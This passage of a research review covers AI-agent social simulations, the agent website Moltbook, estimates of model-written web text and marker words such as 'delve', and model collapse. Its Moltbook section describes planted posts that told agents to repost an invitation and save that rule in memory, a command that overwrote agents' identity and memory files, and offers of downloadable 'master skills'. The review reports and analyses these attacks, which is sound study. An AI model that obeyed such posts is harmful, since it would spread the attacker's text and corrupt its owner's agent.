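The fake-news experiment is the clearest case of a prompt shaping the result. The original prompt explained that people often show confirmation bias and told agents to do the same, and agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning as they accepted the news. Without the instruction, a third of the 30 agents still believed the news at the end, up from two at the start. Plausibility also mattered, because agents nearly always rejected false scientific claims, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, within five rounds.

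For the telephone game, the researchers took 20 texts from the original study and passed each along a chain of 15 agents running on GPT-3.5. They ran every text five times under each of three instructions, for a total of 100 chains per instruction. The instructions were to relay the message as accurately as possible, to simply relay it, or to relay it as inaccurately as possible. Software scored how much of the meaning survived at each step.

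Messages lost their meaning faster when the researchers removed the demand for accuracy. *The PIMMUR Principles* lists the decay of messages among the effects that vanish or reverse under better conditions, but in this experiment the decay got worse and the high accuracy disappeared. Fidelity also depended on the instruction in the earlier retelling experiments.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between telling GPT-3.5 to simply relay a message and telling it to relay the message as inaccurately as possible. Their estimate of this difference (0.044) was larger than their estimate of the effect of removing the demand for accuracy (0.011), but much less certain. The lack of significance therefore does not show that GPT-3.5 distorts messages as much by default as it does when told to.

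Two of the other replications changed the task as well as the prompt. In the original majority experiment, agents read how many others had chosen each answer, but in the new version they had to infer this from a discussion. They may have switched less often because the majority was harder to detect. The friendship experiment provides better evidence that recognition affected the result. Agents in the original version often cited the theory being tested when deciding whom to like, and hiding the relationships lowered the share of balanced friendships by 26 points.

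The new version reproduced the network result, in which a few agents had many friends and many agents had few. In the original version, each new agent saw how many friends the others had before choosing its own. In the new version, it talked to every existing agent and chose based on its impressions.

*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies concerned only with how groups of AI agents behave. Ashery and colleagues' naming game study is exempt because they don't treat the agents as stand-ins for people. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) still raised a similar objection to it in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, arguing that the models' training data could explain the results because the naming game is a well-known experiment. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising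 the game wouldn't explain the collective biases or the tipping points.

The reply is convincing about the biases, because published accounts of the game are unlikely to have taught Llama 3.1 to favour M over Q, or to have made one model so much easier to overturn than another. The agreement is weaker evidence of anything specific to language models. The prompt rewards matching, and in the two-letter game an agent whose first choice matched its partner's repeated that choice 99.4% of the time. Very simple simulated agents, which were not trained on accounts of any experiment, also reach agreement in this game.

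## What spread among agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like website for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It is the largest test so far of whether content spreads among agents outside a laboratory. Researchers could download its posts, comments and vote counts. But unlike the builders of simulated societies, they couldn't see what was in an agent's prompt when it wrote a post or comment, or even tell whether an agent had written it.

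### From a post to an agent's prompt

Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, the program that the mind-virus experiments imitated. An agent joined by installing a file of instructions from the site. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent then added Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of jobs that OpenClaw works through on a timer. Every 30 minutes it downloaded a second file from Moltbook's server and followed the steps in it, such as reading the feed, commenting and sometimes writing a post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes one such list of steps, in which the agent fetches the 25 newest posts, comments on three that interest it, upvotes whatever it finds interesting and follows agents it has upvoted several times.

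An agent following these steps sees posts because they are new. Moltbook could also rank posts by popularity, and moderators could pin them, as *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains. But popularity seems to have mattered little. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes.

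What the agent then writes depends on everything in its prompt. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected OpenClaw's software and concluded that an agent's output is determined mainly by its identity file, its instructions and how the software assembles its prompt. The owner can edit the identity file or tell the agent to post something. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners can also send text to the site with a program of their own.

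According to Ning Li, the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook's database was at first unprotected, and the news site 404 Media found that anyone could use it to post as any agent. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, then began requiring accounts to solve a garbled arithmetic problem before publishing. A person could pass this test by giving the problem to a chatbot, so it doesn't prove that an agent wrote the post.

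### Separating agents from their owners

Ning Li tried to separate the two by timing. An unattended agent should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent will do so at odd times. For each account, he calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li measured how regularly each account posted, using the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between its posts. An account that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had made the five posts needed for a score. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

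I think the second figure is probably too high. The heartbeat controls when an agent checks the site, not whether it posts. If an agent checks exactly on schedule but posts after a random one in five checks, its CoV is about 0.89. It would have to post after more than three quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. The shutdown can also raise an agent's CoV. An agent that makes 22 posts, four hours apart except for one 48-hour gap, has a CoV of about 1.5 and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the shutdown. There are errors in the other direction too, since a person's script can post at perfectly regular times and count as autonomous.

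Li treats the restart as the main check on his method, because every agent needed its access renewed. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, and he concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Yet he also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February and attributes this to unattended agents resuming before people did, which contradicts his first conclusion. His measures of promotional content and account ownership showed no association with timing, so they don't support the classification either.

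The timing of activity also suggests human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Some of that pattern could come from agents on computers that their owners switch off at night. The timing makes it likely that people were behind a lot of the activity, but it can't show who wrote a particular post.

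### Repeated messages

The clearest evidence of copying comes from the site's first three and a half days, 27 to 31 January. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from 6,159 agents and found that 34.1% of the messages were exact duplicates. The most common message, with 2,623 copies, began "we are drowning in text". Others promoted a cryptocurrency or offered a quick way to make money. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts he prints for them add up to about 7.5%.

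Holtz also concludes that agents rarely paraphrased one another, because only 0.20% of randomly sampled pairs of different messages shared more than half their words, but this doesn't follow. With roughly 85,000 different messages, a rate of 0.20% would give the average message about 170 near-copies. Sampling random pairs is a poor way to look for families of similar texts because it rarely picks two members of the same family.

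Exact copying also doesn't show that agents copied from one another. An owner with a script can post the same advertisement 2,000 times without any agent reading it. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March and removed every post that mentioned mbc-20, a token that was the subject of a long spam campaign, which left about 700,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that just 10% of the posts in their data carried a spam flag, so the flag must have missed much of this campaign.

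A phrase can also spread from Moltbook's own instructions. "My human", meaning the agent's owner, appeared about 94 times per 1,000 messages in Holtz's data. Ning Li found similar wording in the installation file, in a suggestion to share "something you helped your human with today". Thousands of agents could therefore have started using the phrase without reading each other's posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the instructions in Moltbook's files strongly affected how agents behaved. They collected 41 archived versions of the files and identified six changes over 40 days. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once, and a redesign of the heartbeat file after 1 March halved the number of daily posts. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a listed step. Anyone who could edit the heartbeat file could reach far more agents than someone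 who wrote a post.

### Short conversations and incomplete data

Almost every study found that agents commented on posts but rarely answered one another's comments.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Depth of replies | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 93.5% of comments got no reply | 19.7% |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January–7 February | 232,000 | 2.2 million | Vast majority of comments replied directly to a post | Not given |
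| Ning Li | 14 days from late January | 226,938 | 447,043 | 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | In 85.6% of conversations, no reply got a reply | 3.3% |

Reciprocity is the share of links in which both agents responded to each other. The figures differ so much partly because Holtz also counted replies to comments, while Ning Li counted only comments on another agent's posts. Also, 39% of the comments in Li's data had no author's name.

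Li's collection also seems to have missed most of the comments, since Brach and colleagues found about five times as many in a shorter period. One of his best-known results is that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, but their 131,399 comments would be only about 6% of the larger collection. The four accounts' comments still look scripted, because nearly all those with a readable date were posted on a single day, 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

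Dube and colleagues studied 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from Moltbook's 100 largest communities, up to 18 February. They classified 47.9% of the comments as polite acknowledgements, promotion or predictable responses that added nothing. These comments came from agents throughout the site, not just the busiest accounts.

Shallow threads make long chains of replies unlikely, but themes could still spread through new posts. Ning Li notes that on average 91% of the content on the site's most famous themes appeared in top-level posts, and takes this as a sign that people injected it. But the content would also appear in top-level posts if agents read about a theme and then wrote their own posts about it.

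### Whether agents changed one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for gradual changes in what agents wrote, first by tracking phrases of one to five words. After an early burst, new phrases kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing at fairly steady rates, so the site didn't settle on a fixed vocabulary. But the measure weights a phrase that appeared twice the same as one that appeared 10,000 times, so it can't show whether a few phrases spread widely.

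Next, they compared posts by meaning. The average for a day's posts soon became almost identical from one day to the next, but individual posts remained very different from each other. The posts didn't converge as the texts in the retelling chains did, which makes sense because each agent had its own identity file and wasn't rewriting the previous agent's text. The stable average isn't evidence of a shared norm, since many unrelated posts would also produce a stable average if the mix of topics stayed the same.

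Individual agents didn't move toward the site's average. The researchers divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether the next ten were closer in meaning to its most upvoted posts than to its least upvoted ones. They weren't, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. The researchers then compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Its posts moved no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

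Earlier studies had reached different conclusions, including a shift toward upvoted patterns (cited by Brach and colleagues) and peer learning (cited by Dube and colleagues). Dube and colleagues suggest that what looks like learning is mostly an agent responding to whatever is in its prompt at that moment. This fits the results of Ming Li and colleagues, because a post could influence an agent's next comment without affecting anything it wrote a week later. But the measures Ming Li and colleagues used would miss some copying, because an agent could add the same borrowed sentence to every post and hardly change the average meaning of its posts.

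Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents had memories. Ming Li and colleagues list memory as a feature of the agents, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they had none that lasted between sessions. The answer probably depends on whether an agent wrote anything about its visit in its memory files.

Posts could still influence later models through training. Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Moltbook posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1%, depending on the amount of training. The same amount of text from Reddit lowered the score to about 21%, so on this test, training on agents' posts was about as harmful as training on people's posts.

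### A chain letter, a church and shared instructions

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked on Moltbook for texts like the ones they had bred in the laboratory. They searched the roughly 700,000 posts left after removing the mbc-20 spam for phrases such as "repost this" or "modify your soul", and about 35,000 posts matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, were attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for related posts that shared a link, an unusual name or a run of ten words, or that had a similar meaning.

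The most prominent case was a chain letter for a community called m/askmoltys. It asked agents to post there about daily life with their humans, to add the full invitation to all their future posts, and to save this rule in memory. An agent that complied would spread the invitation to more readers with each new post. Seven accounts wrote the great majority of the posts, and their timing matched so closely that one person probably ran them all. A few other agents also reposted the invitation, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

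Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the invitation travelled at most one hop. The timeline can't quite show that, because one of the other agents might have copied the text from another reposter while the seven accounts were still active. But it does show the invitation stayed below the threshold for growth, because otherwise posting would have continued.

Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and the shedding of shells, lasted a little longer. Brach and colleagues cite it as an example of agents spontaneously building institutions. Ning Li traces it to a post on 29 January announcing that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. The account posted at irregular intervals, and Li thinks the absurd style suggests a human author. But the style is weak evidence, because a chatbot can easily invent an absurd religion.

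Later posts included a command that installed the church's text over an agent's identity and memory files. In principle, this could have spread the religion without persuading anyone, much like the altered installer in the laboratory copy of Moltbook. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found fewer than ten posts with the command from agents other than the main promoter. The promoter wrote most of the posts about the religion, and other agents' activity continued only briefly after the promoter's slowed down. Some of these other agents may have had owners who had read about the church in the news.

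Ning Li also traced five other themes, including AI consciousness and hostility to humans, to their first posts on the site. None began with a clearly autonomous account. But later posts on a theme weren't necessarily derived from the first one, since pairs of Claude models discuss consciousness without having read Moltbook. All six themes became less common after the shutdown, and Li generally interprets this as a sign that they depended on human effort. Fading novelty or a surge in advertising could also have reduced their share of posts.

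Text may also spread through shared instructions. *When Agents Talk* collects posts that offered a "master skill" to download or asked readers to cast three upvotes immediately. A downloaded skill could influence an agent long after the post had disappeared from its feed. The posts show that somebody tried to spread instructions, but not that any agent followed them.

### How much copying was agent-to-agent

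The only fairly direct evidence of agent-to-agent copying is a few reposts of the chain letter and fewer than ten posts of the church's command. Even these could have come from owners, and nobody has confirmed that a copy was itself copied. Most of the large-scale repetition seems to have come from scripts or shared instructions. My guess is that agents copied only a small part of the repeated text from one another, but the public data aren't enough to estimate a percentage. The search by Papadopoulos and colleagues also relied on explicit phrases, so it could have missed text that spread without an explicit request to spread it.

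To identify a copy with confidence, researchers would need the agent's full prompt from the moment it wrote the post. The prompt would show whether the agent had seen the earlier text and whether its owner had told the agent to repeat it. They would also need the agent's memory and identity files from before and after its visit to Moltbook, to see whether it had saved the text beyond that context. Moltbook's server logs might show which posts each agent downloaded, but OpenClaw keeps the files on owners' machines, so no single company is likely to have all these records.

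Moltbook's operators could learn a lot without those files by hiding a new post from a randomly chosen half of the agents and counting how many in each half later used the post's wording. They could detect a second round of copying by doing the same with the first agents' reposts.

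## Model-typical phrasing on the web, in papers and in speech

On the wider web, there is usually no record of what a model read before it wrote a given text. Researchers therefore estimate how many pages models wrote or edited, and count how often the words and punctuation that models favour appear in web pages, scientific papers and recorded speech.

### How much of the web is model-written

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of roughly monthly web snapshots. They ran each page through Open Pangram, a detector that estimates from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text. It scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and they counted any page that scored at least 0.2, including pages a person wrote and a model then heavily edited.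 In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% met this threshold. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

The 35% figure comes only from pages with a publication date in their code. These make up 10–15% of pages, or at most about 1,500, and are probably not typical of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled only new pages, by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. They tested the longest paragraph of each page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, their detector classed about 35% of new English-language pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

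The digital marketing agency Graphite found a higher figure. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, it sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles published between January 2020 and March 2026, and counted those where detectors attributed most of the text to AI. These made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and the share has stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite had earlier used a different detector and also found roughly equal numbers of AI and human articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

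*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study and covers every language. It analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for the detectors' mistakes, it estimates that 24% of pages with enough text to test contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

| Source | Pages | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
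| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Since early 2025 | About 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |

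### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences are easy to explain. Many web pages are older than ChatGPT, so the model-written share will be lower among all pages than among new ones. Graphite counts only articles, which are quick to produce with a model and often exist to attract search traffic.

The hard case is the gap between 10% and 32.8%. Both figures describe English pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026, and both teams used Open Pangram. Detector error can account for only part of it. A detector catches some share of the AI pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags some share of the human ones (its false-positive rate), so

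flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by humans. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it detects about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. At these rates, if the detector flags 10% of pages, about 13% are actually AI-generated. For the true share to be 32.8%, the detector would have to flag only 28% of AI-generated pages.

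Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and other unusable pages, which together made up 42% of the archive. Even if all of Pew's AI pages were among the remaining 58%, the share would rise only to about 22%. The rest of the difference may come from how the two teams set up the detector. They used different thresholds, and Pew tested the archive's own text files, while Visokay and colleagues first stripped out menus and other standard page elements. At their settings, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

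The usual checks on detectors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But when nearly all pages are human-written, two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%. Dolezal and colleagues chose a detector that made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested it on only 20 human and 20 AI texts of each length. The patterns that the studies share are therefore more reliable than any exact percentage. Both Common Crawl studies found that AI text has risen steadily since 2023 and is much more common on .com sites than on .edu or .gov sites.

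Visokay and colleagues disagree with Graphite about the recent trend. Graphite finds that the model-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all pages has risen faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. A flat share of new pages can still raise the overall share. Suppose 10% of pages are model-written, and each year new pages replace a fifth of the web. If half the new pages are model-written, the overall share rises to 18% after one year and 24% after two. But the yearly increase shrinks, so a flat share of new pages doesn't explain an acceleration.

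The most likely candidate is pages that aren't articles. Visokay and colleagues attribute 79% of the increase since late 2021 to less connected parts of the web, meaning pages that few important sites link to. Examples include the sites of a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a pizza restaurant. Such businesses may now be using models to write their pages or rewrite old ones. On the few hundred most connected domains, only 11.6% of pages contained AI text. The model-written share of what people read may therefore be lower than the model-written share of all pages.

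### Em dashes and marker words

A detector doesn't show which phrases have spread, so Bestvater and colleagues also counted features that models are known to use often. These included em dashes, Oxford commas, constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y", and marker words, which models use much more often than human writers did before 2023. They counted these features only on pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

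| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| Marker words | 11.9 | 21.4 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X" constructions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Marker words more than doubled from the first column to the last, but two-thirds of that rise came between the first and second halves of 2023. The first figure is probably based on very few pages, since a page had to be only months old to count. From late 2023, marker words rose by about a fifth. The list of marker words also includes ordinary words such as "key", "significant" and "essential", which could become more common just because the sample contained more business pages. Em dashes are better evidence of a recent change. They hardly increased before 2025 and have since risen quickly, while marker words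 and "not just X" constructions dipped in early 2026.

These increases could have happened without people changing how they write. If human writers still use about 5 em dashes per 10,000 words, roughly the level of 2023 and 2024, and models now write 35% of the text, models would need to use about 23 per 10,000 words to bring the average to 11.2. That rate is high but believable for a model.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that web pages their detector attributed to AI scored 33% higher than other pages on pairwise similarity in meaning. The AI pages were about twice as positive, and texts also became more positive when models repeatedly took inspiration from them. The difference in positivity between the pages could partly reflect subject matter, since advertisements are positive whether people or models write them.

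They found no significant convergence in style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual writing styles were disappearing. They measured style by the overlap in three-letter sequences between pages, which would barely change even if the web were full of "not just X" constructions.

### Excess words in scientific papers

Scientific papers are easier to study than web pages because they have reliable dates and a long record from before ChatGPT. The excess-word method compares how often a word appears with how often it would be expected to appear, much as statisticians estimate deaths from a heatwave by subtracting the number expected in an ordinary summer.

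Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, applied a simple version to 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. For each of 80 terms, they calculated the share of articles that used it at least once, with 2021 as the ordinary year:

excess = share in 2025 − share in 2021

"Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025, an excess of 22 percentage points. If models caused the entire rise, they influenced at least 22% of the 2025 articles. The true figure would be higher, because a model doesn't use "underscores" in everything it writes. On the same assumption, 97% of the 2025 articles that contain the word have it because of a model (the excess divided by the 2025 share).

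The method works best for words that used to be rare. The share for "enhance" rose from 28.1% to 65.3%, a larger excess, but the word was already common and might have become more so anyway. If its share would have reached 35% without models, its excess would be 30 points instead of 37. Doubling the expected share for "underscores" would change its excess by less than one point. The share for "underscores" was also flat from 2021 to 2022, so its later rise doesn't continue an older trend.

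Checking a list of suspected words can only confirm or rule out those suspicions. Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT and Gemini for further examples, and the models' suggestions included "thus", "moreover" and "furthermore", all of which became less common.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, avoided such a list. They took 14,484 common English words, grouping forms such as "delve" and "delves" together, and measured how often each appeared in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They then fitted a line to each word's yearly frequency and let its slope change in 2022:

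frequency = a + b × (year − 2022) + c × (years since 2022, or 0 before then)

Here b is the trend before 2022 and c is the change in that trend. A word that had been rising steadily since 2015 would have a c near zero, while simple subtraction would count its latest growth as excess. After 2022, 796 words surged in frequency, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. "Underscore" and "emphasize" were among those that surged. The declining words were mostly short and plain, such as "good", "show" and "happen". Changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

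Bekkerman and colleagues found changes in about 7% of the 14,484 words they tested. They consider the affected vocabulary negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in the papers they studied, but they didn't test most of those words. Their better evidence is that in the main text of papers from one large archive, 20 leading surge words made up only 0.25% of all words in 2025, up from 0.11% in 2015. A word can appear in a fifth of all articles and still make up a tiny part of their text. The variety of words in papers also showed no significant change of trend in 2022.

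### Four ways for a word to enter a text

Suppose an engineer's report on a failed backup contains the sentence "This underscores the need for larger disks." A model may have written the whole report. The engineer may have written "This shows we need larger disks" and asked a model to polish it. The engineer may have picked up "underscores" from reading model-written reports. Or the reports' content may have changed, because the company now asks for a recommendation in every report and recommendations tend to use this kind of phrase. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, acknowledge that word counts can't distinguish between the first three explanations.

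Changes in word use that come from a change of subject are the easiest to separate from changes in style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared about 20,000 papers on language technology from before ChatGPT with 17,500 from after it. Some changes clearly came from the research itself, such as the decline of "embedding" and the rise of "prompt". Others were stylistic: "utilize" became more common relative to "use", and "subsequently" relative to "then".

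Miletić and Falk tested which changes a model would make by having GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 paragraphs from 2022 papers, with prompts their colleagues and students had used. The subject of each paragraph stayed the same, so if a word became more common in both the polished paragraphs and later papers, a change in subject probably doesn't explain the increase. Miletić and Falk conclude that the new writing practices come from the use of models. That is likely, but researchers who had learned to write like ChatGPT would produce the same words without using it.

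The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a similar control used by the linguists Tom Juzek and Zina Ward. They cut scientific abstracts in half, had two small Llama models write the second half, and compared the result with what the scientists had written. Because the subject is the same in both versions, the comparison shows which words the models use more often than the scientists do.

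Model-written and model-edited text are much harder to tell apart, and most studies of the web count them together. Kousha and Thelwall cite an earlier finding that 80% of papers that acknowledged using ChatGPT had used it for editing and proofreading. The real proportion is uncertain, because authors may be more willing to admit to that than to having a model write their paper. Editing can also remove words. Karolina Rudnicka, another linguist interviewed by the Reuters Institute, found that ChatGPT deletes "in order to" from drafts. A study that counts only added words can easily miss such deletions.

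The clustering of marker words suggests that whole texts have passed through models. In biomedical papers from 2022, the use of "underscore" was almost uncorrelated with the use of "pivotal" (0.03). By 2024, the correlation was 0.45. If each word had spread separately from person to person, the two would be less likely to appear in the same papers, whereas one session with a model could add both. Somebody who reads a lot of model-written text could also pick up both, so the clustering makes human adoption less likely to be the main cause but doesn't rule it out.

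### Marker words in speech

Speech should be better evidence of whether people have adopted the words themselves, because speakers don't have a chatbot edit their words during a conversation. According to the Reuters Institute, Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and his colleagues found that several words that ChatGPT overuses became more common in academic YouTube talks and conversational podcasts after its release. They included "delve", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous". A student project supervised by Juzek at Florida State University had similar findings for podcasts.

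Podcast conversations are better evidence of a change in speakers' own vocabulary than academic talks are, because they are less likely to be scripted. Academics often prepare a talk in writing, and a speaker who reads out a model's draft hasn't adopted its vocabulary. Some British politicians and journalists suspect that parliamentary speeches opening with "I rise to speak" are model drafts read aloud. Podcast hosts may also read out a scripted introduction or advertisement.

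Even in unscripted speech, the timing of the rise doesn't show that models caused it. Juzek warns that the words might have become more popular without models, and both he and Rudnicka think it more likely that models are speeding up changes already under way. Comparing each word's use with its own earlier trend and with the use of near-synonyms would partly address this concern. If "meticulous" became more common and "careful" didn't, a new interest in careful work would be an unlikely explanation. The most direct test would be to follow individual speakers and record how much model-written text each one reads.

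If people do pick up the words, they can pass them on without using a model. A listener could learn "delve" from a podcast guest who had learned it from ChatGPT, and then use it in an email written without a model. A detector that relies on model-typical wording might eventually mistake such a writer's text for a model's.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" became the best-known marker word, but its use later declined. In Thelwall and Kousha's yearly figures, some other words peaked at about the same time, while others continued to spread.

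| Share of MDPI articles with the word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| nuanced | 0.8% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Scientists probably didn't stop using models in 2025, since the use of "underscores" was still rising fast. Bekkerman and colleagues, who found the same peak for "delve" in the papers they studied, suggest that the word declined because developers released new models with different phrasing and because people learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. They didn't test either explanation.

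There is some evidence that people avoid "delve". Juzek and Ward paid people to choose between pairs of texts, imitating a stage of training in which human ratings shape a model's style. They generally preferred texts with marker words but tended not to prefer texts with "delve" or "nuanced", possibly because both had become notorious. Yet "nuanced" continued to spread in papers. "Underscore" was also on many lists of ChatGPT's favourite words, and this doesn't seem to have slowed its spread.

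New models can explain this mixed pattern more easily, because each model has its own vocabulary. Rudnicka found that ChatGPT tended to write "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar". If authors switch from a model that often uses "delve" to one that often uses "underscores", "delve" will become less common and "underscores" more common, even if no author notices either word. Avoidance may still have made the fall in "delve" steeper, since it lost more than half its share in a year, while "intricate" lost only about a fifth.

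Even after this fall, "delve" was still about four times as common in 2025 as before ChatGPT, perhaps because some authors still used older models or had picked up the word themselves. But the millions of copies in circulation did not keep it at its peak. Its frequency seems to have depended more on current models' tendencies and their users' preferences than on how much text already contained it, though that text may still affect later models through training.

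Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same drafts to successive versions of ChatGPT, where the older ones are still available, and counting how often "delve" appears in the results. If the newer versions use it just as often, authors must be removing it before they publish.

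## What later models inherit from earlier models' text

Developers train new models on older models' text both deliberately and by accident. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these training loops. Developers have models write whole training datasets, refine a model on its own answers, or fine-tune one model on another's output. They also train models on web pages, and models now write a substantial share of new pages.

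### How rare items disappear

When each model trains on the previous model's output, the models can first lose rare content and later produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Its main cause is sampling, which would have an effect even if every model learned its training data perfectly.

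Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reports, of which 997 blame a disk and three blame a fan. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new reports. On average three of them will blame a fan, but the chance that none will is

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

If the next model trains only on the new reports and none of them mentions a fan, that model will never write about fans, and neither will any model after it. The chance that fans have disappeared from the reports is 5% after one generation, about 25% after three and about 60% after ten. For a cause with 30 reports at the start, the chance of disappearing within ten generations is under 1%.

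This process is neutral evolution, without selection or bias, so nothing favours disks. The expected number of fan reports stays at three, and the fan disappears only because a chain that reaches zero fan reports can't produce any more. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a chain eventually contains a single item, and that each item's chance of being the last one equals its original share. The fan therefore has a 0.3% chance of taking over.

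This loss can also be very slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the time a word takes to disappear from a chain of models is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. In the example, a cause with 30 reports would have an even chance of lasting about 85 generations.

Models usually lose rare items faster than this because developers rarely have them sample in exact proportion to what they learned. If an item has probability p and the model chooses between it and one alternative, a temperature of T changes its probability to

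p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.8, the expected number of fan reports falls from 3 to 0.7 in one generation, and about half the time none remain. At this temperature the common cause gains share at every step, so biased transformation adds to the effect of chance.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on the original test text, and this rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

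The researchers generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This favours common wording and repetition, so the experiment shows faster loss than sampling alone would cause. Penalising repetition made the later models worse. But when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

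### Adding new text to the old

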